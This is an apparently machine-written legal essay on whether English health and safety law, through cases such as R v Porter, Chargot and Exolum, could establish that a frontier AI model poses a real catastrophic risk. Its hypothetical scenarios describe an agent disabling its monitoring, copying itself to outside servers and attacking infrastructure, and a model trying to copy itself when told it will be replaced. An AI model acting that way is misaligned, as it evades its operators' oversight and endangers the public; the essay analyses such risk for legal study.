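# Showing that a contested catastrophic AI risk is real rather than fanciful

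## What has to be shown before anyone is hurt

A general safety duty legally requires those running an undertaking to keep people safe from it so far as is reasonably practicable, without listing specific precautions. Britain has had one since 1974. An authority can enforce such a duty before anyone is injured, for instance by prosecuting or serving a notice, but it must then show that a risk existed. This is easy to show for a scaffold without a guard rail, but much harder for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, because the harm in question is a catastrophe that has never happened and qualified people disagree about whether it could.

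Suppose a company in London trains a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and releases it to the public. Millions of people use it to write emails and computer code, and nothing goes wrong. Six months later, an inspector alleges that releasing the model exposed the public to a risk of mass death, and that the company could have done more to prevent this. The company replies that no such risk exists and that the allegation is speculation.

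### Which catastrophe

The inspector would have to say what she is afraid of. One candidate is misuse risk, which is the risk that people use a model to cause serious harm, such as with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. In one possible scenario, a man with a biology degree wants to grow and release a dangerous virus, but the instructions he finds online are incomplete and his cultures keep dying. He describes the failure to the model, which identifies his mistake, and over some months he gets past several steps that would otherwise have stopped him. He releases the virus and it spreads. A sceptic can dispute any part of this scenario. The model might refuse to help, its advice might be no better than a textbook's, or the man might fail in the laboratory anyway.

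The other candidate is loss-of-control risk, the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Nobody has to intend harm. Suppose the company runs the model as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and gives it access to its servers. Training has left the model with a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended, and human oversight gets in the way of that goal. The model disables the monitoring, copies itself to outside computers and breaks into systems that people depend on, such as a water supply. By the time the operators notice, they cannot shut down every copy. The doubts about this scenario concern the model more than any person: whether training produces such goals, whether a model would act on them outside a test, and whether it could succeed against people trying to stop it.

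### Exposure to a risk

In Britain, section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to conduct its undertaking so as to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that people it does not employ "are not thereby exposed to risks to their health or safety". An employer breaks this duty by exposing people to a risk, even if no one is injured. The duty does not cover risks to money or property. The terms of section 3 would cover a cyberattack that shut down the equipment in a hospital, but not one that only emptied bank accounts.

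The prosecution must first prove that the defendant's undertaking exposed people to a risk. Under section 40, *Onus of proving limits of what is practicable etc*, the accused must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. Solicitors Journal's *Sweet tangerine* (2011) describes this as a "seemingly straightforward" principle that lawyers had fought over for years.

The two sides also prove their points to different standards. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces much of the Act, sets these out in *Proving the offence*, a guide for its inspectors. The prosecution must make the jury or magistrates sure of guilt, which is the criminal standard. The defendant need only show that its account of what was practicable is more likely true than not. If the prosecution evidence on an issue could not properly support a conviction, the judge can rule that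 there is no case to answer, which ends the trial before the jury decides anything.

The leading case on what "risk" means in section 3 concerns two cooling towers at the Science Museum in London. Inspectors found bacteria in the museum's water cooling plant that cause legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia that people catch by breathing in contaminated droplets. The arts minister confirmed in a written parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1989) that the museum faced a charge under the 1974 Act. Nobody had caught the disease, so the trustees argued that the prosecution had not established any actual risk to the public. The Crown Court convicted them, and they appealed.

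In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993) the Court of Appeal rejected the argument. Lord Justice Steyn held that the ordinary meaning of "risks" conveys a possibility of danger. XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger* reports that the court thought a test of "actual danger" would be a "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act. Steyn also preferred his reading because inspectors would find it harder to use their powers to investigate and serve notices if they had to wait for the danger to become actual.

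So the prosecution did not have to trace a droplet from the tower to a visitor's lungs. By the same reasoning, an inspector who alleged misuse risk would not have to find someone who had built a weapon with the model's help. But the comparison makes the AI case look slightly stronger than it is. The museum's inspectors could test the water for the bacteria. An inspector can also test a model for dangerous knowledge or a tendency to evade its operators, but the real-world significance of a bad result is much more open to argument than that of legionella in a cooling tower.

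Later cases made the prosecution's task easier in one respect. In *R v Chargot* (2008), a worker, Shaun Riley, died when his dumper truck tipped over and buried him under its load. There were no witnesses, and investigators never established the precise cause. The defendants argued that the prosecution had to identify and prove the particular acts or omissions that broke the duty. The House of Lords disagreed. According to CMS's *R v Chargot*, the prosecution only had to prove circumstances that exposed people to a material risk, one that a reasonable person "would appreciate and take steps to guard against". Under this ruling, the inspector in the London case would not have to begin by proving which safeguard the company should have added.

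*Chargot*, though, is less helpful than it seems to someone prosecuting before any harm has occurred. The Lords accepted that the accident could itself be evidence of the risk. According to 9SJS's *Chargot Limited*, Lord Hope, who gave the leading judgment, treated an injury to an employee at work as prima facie proof of a breach, after which the burden moved to the defendant under section 40. An inspector can't rely on that reasoning if there has been no accident. She can still prosecute, because Lord Justice Hughes said plainly in *R v Tangerine Confectionery and Veolia* (2011) that these offences don't require an injury. He added, as The In-House Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine* explains, that the cause of any injury is a matter for the judge at sentencing, not part of the offence. But she needs other evidence of the risk.

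She also has to show that people could have foreseen the danger. Earlier in 2011 the Supreme Court had decided *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a civil claim about workers' hearing loss under the Factories Act 1961. It held that foreseeability bears on whether something counts as a risk or as unsafe at all. The In-House Lawyer notes that the ruling raised the same issue for the criminal offences in the 1974 Act. For a frontier developer, that would focus attention on what it and others in the field knew when it released the model, including its own test results.

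A possibility of danger is not always enough. In *R v Porter* (2008) the Court of Appeal allowed a headmaster's appeal against his conviction after a three-year-old boy jumped from some playground steps, hurt his head and later died in hospital. New Law Journal's *Tort* (2008) gives the rule that the risk must be real, not fanciful or hypothetical, and adds that no single objective test separates the two, although a jury can weigh several factors. The museum's trustees were guilty although nobody fell ill, so a conviction doesn't require an injury, and *Porter* shows that an injury isn't enough for one. A prosecutor without an injury is therefore not at a disadvantage in principle, but in practice she lacks the most persuasive evidence.

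### What the developer would then have to prove

If the inspector proves exposure to a real risk, the company must show that it did all that was reasonably practicable. HSE's guide describes this as weighing the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, of the measures that would avert it. The company succeeds only if the two are in gross disproportion, with the risk insignificant relative to the sacrifice. In an AI case, the measures might include longer testing before release, checks on who is using the model, removing dangerous biology from the training data, or keeping the model off the market altogether. The last would cost the company nearly everything the model could earn, so the parties would argue hardest over it.

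The likelihood of harm also matters to this weighing. The guide cites *R v HTM* (2006), in which the Court of Appeal treated the chance that a risk would materialise as relevant to what was reasonably practicable. A developer whose expert thinks catastrophe wildly improbable can therefore use her evidence to argue both that the risk was not real and that it was too small to justify the expense of further precautions. The burden of proof differs between these arguments. The jury must acquit the company if it is unsure whether a real risk existed. But the company has to persuade the jury that further precautions were more likely than not to have been beyond what was reasonably practicable, so the jury should convict if it finds the two sides' accounts on that question equally likely.

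Parliament deliberately put the burden on the defendant. In 1975 an MP asked for section 40 to be changed so that the prosecution would carry it. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants "will already have considered as part of their statutory duty" what means were practicable (Hansard, 1975). That reasoning applies fairly well to AI developers, since they hold most of the information about how they built and tested their models. The Court of Appeal later upheld this burden in *R v Davies* (2002) as justified, necessary and proportionate.

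HSE advises prosecutors to call evidence, as part of their own case, about the measures the defendant could have taken, because they may not get the chance after that case closes. This is usually expert evidence and industry guidance. If most frontier developers ran a particular test before release and the defendant did not, the inspector would want the jury to hear about it early.

### Whether the 1974 Act reaches an AI developer

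All this assumes that the Act covers the company's conduct. The Act's wording might cover it. HSE's policy on section 3 requires an employer or self-employed person, a risk to somebody else's health or safety, and a connection between that risk and how the business runs. Few frontier developers could deny being employers, but they would contest the connection, since in a misuse case the immediate danger comes from a stranger. HSE regards control over the activity and the place where it happens as very important, though not always decisive. A company that runs a model on its own servers and can cut off a user keeps a good deal of control. A company that publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) lets anybody run a copy elsewhere, and could argue that whatever people do with those copies is no longer part of its undertaking. Another obstacle is that the Act applies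 outside Great Britain only where an order extends it, and most frontier developers have their headquarters abroad.

HSE describes its role mainly in terms of the workplace. In a statement that HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) dates to January 2026, HSE said that the Act sets goals without prescribing methods and so applies whatever the technology. Its examples cover AI in workplaces, machinery and hazardous plant, but not developers of frontier models. Ministers have gone somewhat further on suppliers. A written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament confirms that section 6 of the Act, which requires those who design or supply articles for use at work to ensure that they are safe, covers AI and machine learning software. Highways Magazine reported this as a warning that makers of AI systems could go to prison if their systems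 harmed workers, though a health and safety lawyer it quoted called the directors' offence "hard to prosecute". Section 6 easily covers a defective warehouse robot, but it does not cover a virus that a customer grows at home.

Enforcement policy further limits the cases HSE takes up. HSE still cites a 1975 letter from the Secretary of State saying that the safety authorities were not responsible for the safety of products sold to the public, and it gives consumer safety a low priority where other regulators have responsibilities. It may still act where there is a high level of risk, or where danger is serious and imminent and the responsible authority lacks adequate powers. An inspector who relied on either exception would have to judge the size of the risk before opening the case.

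There is no known prosecution of an AI developer under the 1974 Act. The 2025 cases that the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn reviewed include falls from height at British Airways and the death of a contractor at the Port Talbot steelworks, for which Tata Steel was fined £1.5 million. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* set out the case for future binding requirements on developers of highly capable general-purpose models, which suggests that ministers did not think the Act was sufficient.

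A frontier developer is therefore unlikely to face a charge under section 3 soon, and *Porter* is more useful as a model. Any law that an authority can enforce before harm occurs needs some way to separate real dangers from imagined ones, and legislators have written their own versions of this test into the recent AI statutes. The English cases set out the test unusually clearly and show who has to prove what.

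### Why disagreement matters most at the first stage

It was already settled before the museum's trial that legionella could kill, and the trustees complained instead that the prosecution had not shown any actual danger to the public. With a frontier model, experts disagree about the hazard itself. They dispute whether a model gives a would-be attacker anything that matters, and whether a system could escape its operators' control at all. The jury has to be sure only that a catastrophe is a real possibility, not that it will happen or is even likely. An expert who puts the chance at one in ten and another who puts it at one in a thousand might both accept that. But an equally qualified witness may say that the catastrophe has no plausible mechanism and belongs in fiction. Unless the prosecution gives the jurors a good reason to reject that evidence, they can hardly be sure that the risk is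 real, and the company never has to explain what more it could have done.

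## The test in R v Porter, applied to frontier AI

The only expert witness in *R v Porter* told the jury that the defendant had created no foreseeable danger, but the jury convicted. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in May 2008, and its reasons are the closest thing English law has to a method for telling a real risk from a fanciful one.

### The playground steps

James Porter had run Hillgrove School in North Wales since 1975, according to *Child's play* by his barristers, Harrington and Forlin (2008). The school was a converted private house on rugged ground, with a flight of brick steps between its upper and lower playgrounds. On 7 July 2004, 59 children were outside for morning break. One teacher was on duty, in the upper playground, with an assistant. She was away for about 30 seconds, according to the barrister Douglas Leach in Personnel Today. In that time a boy of three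 and three-quarters jumped from the fourth step, a drop of 22.5 inches, lost his footing and landed face down. Doctors would have expected him to recover from the head injury, but in hospital he caught and died of MRSA, an infection that resists common antibiotics.

HSE ordered the school to put a gate across the steps, then prosecuted Porter under section 3 for exposing children to the risk of falling down them. The prosecution called no expert. It relied on two witnesses from schools that supervised children more closely, following 1991 government guidance that suggested two teachers for every 26 nursery children. But nobody showed that the guidance applied to playgrounds, and those schools had worse safety records than Porter's. Estates Gazette reports that the defence expert said he had never, in 30 years, known anyone question such well-built outdoor steps under the 1974 Act. The jury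 convicted Porter by eleven to one.

The law report *Regina v Porter* reproduces the central passage of the appeal court's judgment, given by Lord Justice Moses. He said that no single test separates real risks from hypothetical ones, but that the distinction can't simply be left to the jury's good sense. Jurors have to weigh "important indicia", none of them decisive. Four mattered at Hillgrove. Nobody had reported an accident on the steps, although children had used them unsupervised daily for years. Small children slipping or jumping is part of everyday life. The prosecution could find nothing wrong with how the steps were built. And no governor, parent or teacher had raised a concern about the steps or about the many other places in the playgrounds where a child might jump. The gate and the extra teacher played no part in the court's reasoning. It thought that these four points together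 left no evidence of a real risk, so the trial judge should have withdrawn the case from the jury once all the evidence was in.

The list is open-ended, and a jury in another case could weigh other factors, such as test results. Austin Stoton, a barrister writing for the chambers 2 Bedford Row, complains that this "surprisingly short judgment" laid down no principle of law at all. He has a point, particularly when the test is applied to AI. Everyone in *Porter* knew that a child can fall down steps, but the court doubted whether such an ordinary danger deserved the attention of the criminal law. Moses's indicators are a tool for screening out trivial risks. In an AI case, a court would have to use them to screen out imaginary risks, because the hazard itself is in dispute.

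### How later courts have read Porter

The House of Lords discussed *Porter* in *R v Chargot* that December. Lord Hope called it an exceptional case but said it made the important point that the law does not aim for an environment entirely free of risk. It deals with material risks, the kind any reasonable person would guard against.

In a less familiar passage of his speech, he said that where nobody has been injured, the prosecution must identify the particular risk and also prove how the defendant broke the duty. In cases like the London developer's, that removes much of the freedom *Chargot* gave prosecutors, and an inspector would probably have to say which safeguard was missing.

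Lord Hope's words about the reasonable person soon raised the question of whether the prosecution must prove that the defendant should have foreseen the risk. In *R v EGS Ltd* (2009), a nine-year-old boy had leaned through a gap beside an electric gate to press the button that opened it, and the gate crushed him. The trial judge stopped the case against the firm that had installed the electrics, partly because the prosecution had not shown that the firm should have foreseen the risk. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision. It treated the reasonable person as a useful way of asking whether a risk is more than trivial or fanciful, which is all that the prosecution has to prove. Lord Justice Dyson described a risk as a present potential danger "the existence of which may or may not be appreciated".

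*Tangerine and Veolia* (2011) moved part of the way back. An employee of Tangerine had died in a jelly-bean machine (New Law Journal, *Risky business*, 2011), and an agency worker for Veolia had died while picking litter beside a dual carriageway, when a lorry hit the van following him. Lord Justice Hughes held that foreseeability is part of the jury's enquiry into whether a material risk exists, but both appeals failed. The ruling gave defendants little, Solicitors Journal explains, because the employer has to be able to foresee only the general danger, such as a machine crushing somebody, and not the chain of events that causes it. In *Controlled risks*, Veal, who had acted for the prosecution, quotes Hughes as saying that employers have a duty "to think deliberately about things which are not obvious". A prosecutor of an AI developer could therefore leave the details of a future attack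 unspecified, provided people in the field could foresee an attack of that kind.

The most direct attempt to extend *Porter* failed in 2015. Mary Whiting, who was 79, died on a pedestrian crossing at Luton Airport when a waiting lorry moved off. The driver said that she had been in his blind spot, and a jury acquitted him of causing death by careless driving. HSE prosecuted the airport's operator and the company that had designed the crossing. The crossing was two metres wide, it had no lines to hold vehicles back, and the gap in the railings was much wider than the crossing. The designer argued that society tolerates vehicles hitting pedestrians as an incident of everyday life. In *C-T Aviation Solutions Ltd v Regina (Health and Safety Executive)* (2015), the Court of Appeal replied that *Porter* had put no gloss on the statute. It thought that if similar risks elsewhere were a complete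 answer to a charge, comparisons with lower standards could lead to a "race to the bottom".

Of these later appeals, the closest to an AI prosecution concerned a petrol pipeline. Thieves had drilled into it in Lincolnshire, and the operator, Exolum, had sealed the hole with a temporary clamp. In March 2018 Exolum suspected a leak and sent contractors to dig down to the clamp while the pipe still carried petrol at about 55 bar. They found it dripping like a fast tap. Nothing caught fire and nobody was hurt. Exolum argued that the danger was hypothetical, a "risk of a risk", because there had been no high-pressure jet and nothing to ignite it. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Exolum Pipeline System LTD v Health And Safety Executive* (2024). "It was pure chance that the leak was not larger," it said, and it rejected the argument that there is no risk without an identifiable source of ignition.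 It reduced the fines from £2.3 million to £1.5 million but left the convictions in place.

By analogy with the source of ignition in *Exolum*, an inspector who alleges misuse risk would not have to identify a particular terrorist. But the experts in *Exolum* all knew the dangers of petrol and agreed that anyone who suspects a leak should take the pressure off the pipe before digging. An AI developer's expert could deny that the model is dangerous at all.

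In each of these appeals the court wanted a jury to decide whether the risk was real, and *Porter* remains the exception. A judge who heard credible evidence that a model was dangerous would therefore probably let the case go to the jury. The two sides would then argue about the indicators.

### The accident-free record

No frontier model has caused mass death, and a developer would raise this first because Moses called the absence of earlier accidents "highly relevant". The weight of a record without accidents depends on how long it is and whether the models it covers are alike.

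Suppose that every use of the steps carries the same chance *p* of an accident, and that one use does not affect another. The chance of getting through *n* uses without an accident is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this at 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true chance were higher than this, such a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty. For large *n*, the formula gives roughly 3/*n*.

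Nobody counted how often Porter's steps were used, but 54 uses a day over 29 school years of 190 days comes to about 300,000, which seems plausible for a playground with 59 children in it. The bound is then about 1 in 100,000 per use. The public has used frontier models for four years, with new models constantly replacing old ones. If each year counts as one exposure, the bound is about 53% a year. The actual danger may be tiny, but the record does not rule out a risk up to that level. Even with a 50% chance of catastrophe every year, four years without one would still happen one time in sixteen.

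The comparison is a little unfair to the developer, because Porter's record is counted per use and the other figure is per year. Porter's record looks less impressive when counted in years.

| What is counted | Number without an accident | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the steps (illustrative) | 300,000 | about 1 in 100,000 per use |
| Years of the steps | 29 | about 10% a year |
| Years of changing frontier models | 4 | about 53% a year |
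| Uses of frontier models (illustrative) | 1 billion | about 3 in 1 billion per use |
| Serious attempts at misuse (illustrative) | 20 | about 14% per attempt |

The developer could reply, as in the fourth row, that we should count uses rather than years, because people have used these models billions of times without a catastrophe. The chance per use must indeed be minute, but there will be billions more uses, so changing the unit doesn't make the coming year any safer. After *n* clean uses, the bound on the chance of at least one accident in the next *m* is 1 − 0.05^(*m*/*n*). If people use the models as much next year as in each of the last four, *m*/*n* is one quarter and the bound is 53% again. If use keeps doubling every year, next year will contain more uses than the previous four years together, and the bound rises to about 96%.

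All this assumes that the exposures are alike. The steps stayed the same for decades, and small children are much alike. At Luton, the crossing itself had changed. The designer pointed out that there had been a crossing on that road for many years without incident, but the one it designed had been in its final position only since February 2009, and Mrs Whiting died on it that May. Years of safety at the old crossing were weak evidence about the new one, though the Court of Appeal left the point to the jury. A frontier developer that releases a more capable model is in much the same position. The London company's model has been public for six months, which is too short a record to put a useful upper limit on the risk over the next year.

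Most of the billion uses are irrelevant to the risk of misuse, because a request for help with a cover letter does not test whether the model would help make a weapon. The relevant exposures are attempts by people who mean to cause mass death, have some ability to do so, and are using a model good enough to make a difference. Nobody knows how many there have been. If there were twenty and all of them failed, the record would still be consistent with a chance of success as high as about 14% per attempt.

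The count is harder still for loss of control. A million copies of one model share any flaw that training left in them, so they do not amount to a million independent trials. If that flaw matters only when an agent has access to important systems and a reason to evade its operators, we learn nothing about it from uses in which the agent had neither. The record is also no longer free of incidents, since AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026, though nobody died. *Exolum* suggests that a prosecutor might use such a near miss as evidence of a more serious risk, just as a drip from a pipeline can be evidence of the risk of a jet. She would still have to show that the agents' behaviour could have led to something far worse, as the pipeline experts did when they explained how a failing seal gives way.

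The developer still has an argument, because Moses himself did not insist on close comparison. He counted children who merely walked up and down the steps as well as those who jumped, and he also considered the walls, the fire escape and a raised flower bed. A jury might treat billions of harmless uses just as generously, and some of those users must have had bad intentions. The record is fairly good evidence that catastrophe is not easy to cause with the models people have had so far, but much weaker evidence about a new model that can do what the old ones couldn't.

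A weak record doesn't prove the prosecution's case either. The 53% bound is no reason to think a catastrophe is likely, and a prosecutor who told a jury otherwise would be misleading them. If the jurors accept the calculation, the developer loses a good defence point, but the prosecution still has to prove the risk by other means.

### Everyday risk

A company accused of creating a misuse risk would argue that dangerous knowledge has always been available. Libraries hold microbiology textbooks, search engines find papers, and universities train people who could do harm. The company would compare its model to the steps in Porter, which added little to the risk children already face from jumping off things. Whether the comparison holds depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with those other tools. If the model provides no uplift, the company has a strong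 argument that its undertaking exposed nobody to a risk.

If the model does add something, the argument gets much weaker. The Court of Appeal noted that Luton Airport had brought pedestrians and vehicles together for its own business. A developer likewise brings expert knowledge and millions of strangers together for its own business. The developer also could not rely on rivals having released equally dangerous models, because that is the race to the bottom that troubled the court.

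The company would add that a criminal does the killing, not the model. *Veolia* is a partial answer. A member of the public drove the lorry, but Veolia's conviction stood because working beside fast traffic had exposed its people to the risk of a collision. But careless drivers are normal on roads, while a person who sets out to kill thousands is rare and acts deliberately. None of these judgments decides whether an employer is responsible for the risk that such a person will use its product.

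Loss of control has no everyday counterpart, so *Porter* gives the company little help under this heading. Ordinary software crashes, deletes the wrong files and sends emails to the wrong people. If an AI agent did the same, a court might well say that the risk was part of everyday life, as Moses LJ said of a child falling on steps. But ordinary software does not disable its monitoring and copy itself to outside computers. The company may not need *Porter*, however, because no juror has seen an AI system escape, and an unfamiliar risk is easier to dismiss as science fiction.

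### Nothing wrong with the construction

Moses remarked that nobody had suggested how the steps might have been better built. In the Luton case the prosecution suggested many improvements, and the Court of Appeal found "ample evidence of material risk" in the wide gap combined with the missing lines. A prosecutor with no casualty needs such suggestions both to show that the risk is real and to prove where the breach lay, as *Chargot* requires.

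She could probably find some for misuse. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run a second program that screens conversations for them, and check who is asking. If the London company left out one of these safeguards, or if testers got round one in an afternoon, she can point to that failure as an engineer would point to a missing handrail. The company might answer that it did what everyone else does. The gate installer had evidence that the position of its button was common practice, and HSE's inspector agreed that no standard prohibited it, but the Court of Appeal still thought that a jury should decide.

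Loss of control is much harder to argue as a fault in construction. Developers do not write a model's goals line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can yet read through them and find the fault. An inspector can criticise what surrounds the model, such as servers it should not have been able to reach or monitoring it was able to switch off. She can also rely on tests in which it misbehaved. But she can't compare the model with a sound one, because there is no agreed specification for a model that is safe in this sense. The defence expert in *Porter* could look at the steps and say that they were well made, but no expert can honestly say that about the inside of a frontier model. In ordinary life that gap in knowledge would be a reason for caution, but in a criminal trial it mostly helps the defendant, because the prosecution must prove the risk.

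### Concern among responsible people

Hillgrove's governors, parents and teachers had noticed no danger in the steps, and Porter's risk assessment had identified no particular danger there either. A frontier developer seems to be in a very different position from the headmaster. The heads of several leading AI companies have publicly warned that the technology could lead to catastrophe, and developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release. A company that tested whether its model could help with biological weapons would find it hard to argue to a jury that no sensible person worries about that risk. Counsel for HSE made a similar argument in *Exolum*, that the experts thought it prudent to reduce the pressure because there was a real risk.

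The company could plausibly answer that its executives were talking about future models or AI in general, or exaggerating the power of what they sell. It could also say that it tested for a danger only to rule it out. Relying on this evidence may also discourage developers from looking for dangers, since the developer that looks hardest gives a prosecutor the most documents. The case law partly removes that incentive. Under *EGS* a risk exists whether or not anyone has noticed it, and a company that chose not to look has little excuse given Hughes's duty to think about what is not obvious.

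Concern about misuse is probably easier to put before a jury, because people worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks long before language models existed. A narrower group worries about loss of control. It includes many people who build the systems, but others just as qualified disagree with them. A jury could not treat this divided opinion like the silence of Hillgrove's parents or the agreement among the pipeline experts.

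Exolum's senior managers had not expected a significant leak, but the Court of Appeal called this irrelevant because whether a foreseeable risk exists is an objective question of fact. By the same logic, an AI executive's fear does not prove that a risk exists. It can show that people in the field foresaw the danger, which *Tangerine* makes part of the enquiry. To prove that the danger exists, the prosecution needs a witness who can explain how the harm would come about and defend that explanation against an opposing expert who says it couldn't.

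## Proof when qualified experts disagree

English judges usually let a jury choose between two qualified experts who contradict each other. The main exception comes from a murder case about babies who had stopped breathing, and a frontier developer's lawyers would try to show that it applies to their client.

### When experts seem to cancel out

Three of Angela Cannings's four children died in infancy. In 2002 a jury at Winchester convicted her of murdering two of them, Jason and Matthew, by smothering. Nobody had seen her harm a child, and the bodies showed no physical signs of it. The prosecution relied mainly on experts who thought three natural deaths in one family too rare to believe. The defence experts could not say why the boys had died, but thought the deaths could have been natural.

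In *R v Cannings* (2004) the Court of Appeal gave its reasons for quashing both convictions. Lord Justice Judge thought the case against Cannings had wrongly started by assuming that deaths like these were unnatural unless somebody could show a natural cause, a view one pathologist described as a "current dogma". He held that ruling out every known natural cause leaves the cause unknown and does not prove a killing. A study awaiting publication described two families in which doctors had traced both infant deaths to a single condition, though they could not have explained those deaths a few years earlier. Judge expected new research to change some of the honest opinions on both sides of the Cannings case too.

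He therefore gave prosecutors a rule for cases where two or more infants in a family have died without explanation. If reputable experts seriously disagree about the cause, and a body of them cannot exclude natural causes "as a reasonable (and not a fanciful) possibility", they should not prosecute the parents for murder without cogent evidence from outside the dispute, such as signs of violence. He added that it will often be unsafe to proceed when the outcome of such a trial depends almost entirely on a serious disagreement between distinguished experts.

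A frontier developer could use *Cannings* to argue against being charged, or on appeal, but would find it harder to stop a trial halfway through with it. The developer would say that it is in the same position, because the science is young and distinguished experts disagree about whether there is any danger at all. But the court also said that Cannings had had a case to answer, and that the trial judge was right to leave it to the jury. The convictions were undermined largely by new evidence, including research published after the trial and signs of a possible genetic problem in the family.

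The following year another mother, Chaha'oh Niyol Kai-Whitewind, argued that the experts in her case had cancelled each other out. The Court of Appeal disagreed. According to the summary in *Kai-Whitewind, Regina v*, it compared the case to an alleged strangulation in which pathologists disagree about the cause of death, a kind of dispute that juries regularly decide. The jury also knew that she had spoken about killing the baby, that she may have delayed reporting his death, and that she had chosen not to give evidence. LCCSA's *R v Chaha'oh Niyol Kai-Whitewind (2005)* distinguishes the case from *Cannings* by this additional evidence.

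*Hookway & Anor v R* (2011), a robbery appeal, narrowed *Cannings* further. The prosecution's scientist estimated a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody unrelated to the defendants had left the DNA in a getaway car. The defence scientist agreed that the DNA could be theirs, but thought the samples were too mixed to support any such figure. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions. It said that there was other evidence, that the scientists disagreed about how strong the DNA evidence was, not about whether there was any, and that the jury could decide the defence scientist was being too cautious.

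An inspector would want evidence that jurors can understand without deciding which expert is right. Examples include a log showing that an agent switched off its monitoring, or a message in which an employee warned that the model had guided a tester through a dangerous procedure. Experts would still argue about what this evidence meant, but the jury could be sure that the event had happened.

She would also have to avoid the mistake that the court corrected in *Cannings*, which was treating an unknown as proof of guilt. She would make the same mistake if she argued that the danger must be real because nobody can prove the model safe.

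### What the expert has to bring to court

A court may refuse to hear a qualified expert's opinion. In England the main rules are in chapter 7 of the Criminal Practice Directions and Part 19 of *The Criminal Procedure Rules 2025*, which The Academy of Experts' *Criminal Procedure Rules changes for experts* dates to 6 October 2025. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Expert Evidence*, a guide for prosecutors, lists factors that a court may consider, including the quality of the data, the validity of the method, the margin of uncertainty, and whether the expert has explained how safe her inferences are. The court must also look for flaws, such as an insufficiently tested hypothesis or a conclusion that does not follow from the findings.

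The rules do not require a consensus. If opinion is divided, the court can ask where the witness's view falls in the range and whether she has properly explained why she holds it. HSE's *The report* tells experts in safety prosecutions to summarise that range and give reasons for their own view. Since November 2025 they must also disclose any authoritative advice or warning relevant to the report, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Fourth Amendment to the Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2025) explains. Experts who think an AI catastrophe likely, and those who doubt it, would therefore have to include each other's views in their reports.

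Most people who know frontier models well work for the companies that build them, or used to, but that does not disqualify them from giving expert evidence. The Crown Prosecution Service cites *R v Stubbs* (2006), in which a bank employee gave expert evidence about the online banking system that another employee was accused of using to defraud the bank. The jury has to know about the connection to decide how much weight to give the evidence.

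English courts rarely exclude expert evidence altogether. For a new technique, the Crown Prosecution Service points to the factors in *Lundy v R* (2013), a Privy Council decision: whether the technique can be tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, and whether people in the field generally accept it. Much AI safety research would do reasonably well on testability, since other researchers can often repeat an experiment on a model. It would do worse on error rate, because nobody knows how often a bad test result predicts a disaster outside the test.

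These questions closely follow the ones the United States Supreme Court set out in *Daubert v Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The families of two children with birth defects blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Published studies of pregnant women had found no such effect, so the families' experts relied on animal experiments, chemical comparisons and a fresh analysis of the published data. The lower courts excluded this evidence because scientists did not generally accept the methods. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was only one of several considerations, and that the judge must decide whether the reasoning was scientifically valid. The court of appeals then excluded the evidence again under the new test, and the families lost the case.

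This approach is now part of Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The Supreme Court added "more likely than not" in an amendment that took effect in December 2023, because some judges had been leaving these questions to the jury.

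*General Electric v Joiner* (1997) is the more dangerous precedent for anyone alleging an AI catastrophe. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, had worked with fluid containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. His experts relied partly on a study in which infant mice injected with massive doses developed a different kind of cancer. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide, and need not admit one connected to the data "only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert", meaning only because the expert says so.

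Suppose that researchers testing a model tell it that they are about to replace it, and it tries to copy itself to another server. An expert cites this test and testifies that the London company's model could escape and kill thousands of people. The test is real data, but the gap between it and her conclusion is about as wide as the gap between the mice and Joiner. She would have to show that the released model behaves in the same way, that it could get out of the company's systems, and that it could then do damage on that scale. A defence expert who says that a language model only predicts the next word, and so could never do any of this, would likewise have to show that the second claim follows from the first.

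Published standards might help the experts on both sides. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed a fairly small set of reported American cases. They found that complying with a standard almost never settles liability, and they expect AI standards to enter court mainly as a basis for expert testimony. A witness who had followed a recognised testing protocol could at least say that she had not invented her method herself.

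### Proving that something is possible

The prosecution's best argument starts from a difference between murder and a safety offence. In *Cannings* the prosecution had to make the jury sure that the mother had killed her sons, so a defence expert who said that they might have died naturally was enough to create a doubt. Under section 3 of the 1974 Act, the prosecution has to prove a possibility, so a defence expert who says that catastrophe might happen, but probably won't, has conceded much of the prosecution's case. To create a doubt, the expert has to say that there is no real possibility, or that the jury cannot be sure there is one.

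On this view, a credible minority of experts may be enough to show that a risk is real. If a third of the qualified people in a field think a model could cause mass death, and their reasons survive cross-examination, a juror could hardly call the danger fanciful.

There are two uncertainties here, and the argument works for only one of them. Let *w* be the weight that a juror gives to the alarmed expert being right about how the harm could happen, and let *a* be the chance of a catastrophe if she is right. If she is wrong, the chance is zero. The juror's overall estimate is then

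*p* = *w* × *a*

With *w* at 20% and *a* at 5%, *p* is 1%. The prosecutor would say that a 1% chance of mass death is plainly a possibility of danger, and that the juror can be sure of it without deciding which expert is right. The defence would answer that the juror is sure only of her own uncertainty, since she thinks there is an 80% chance that the model never endangered anyone in this way.

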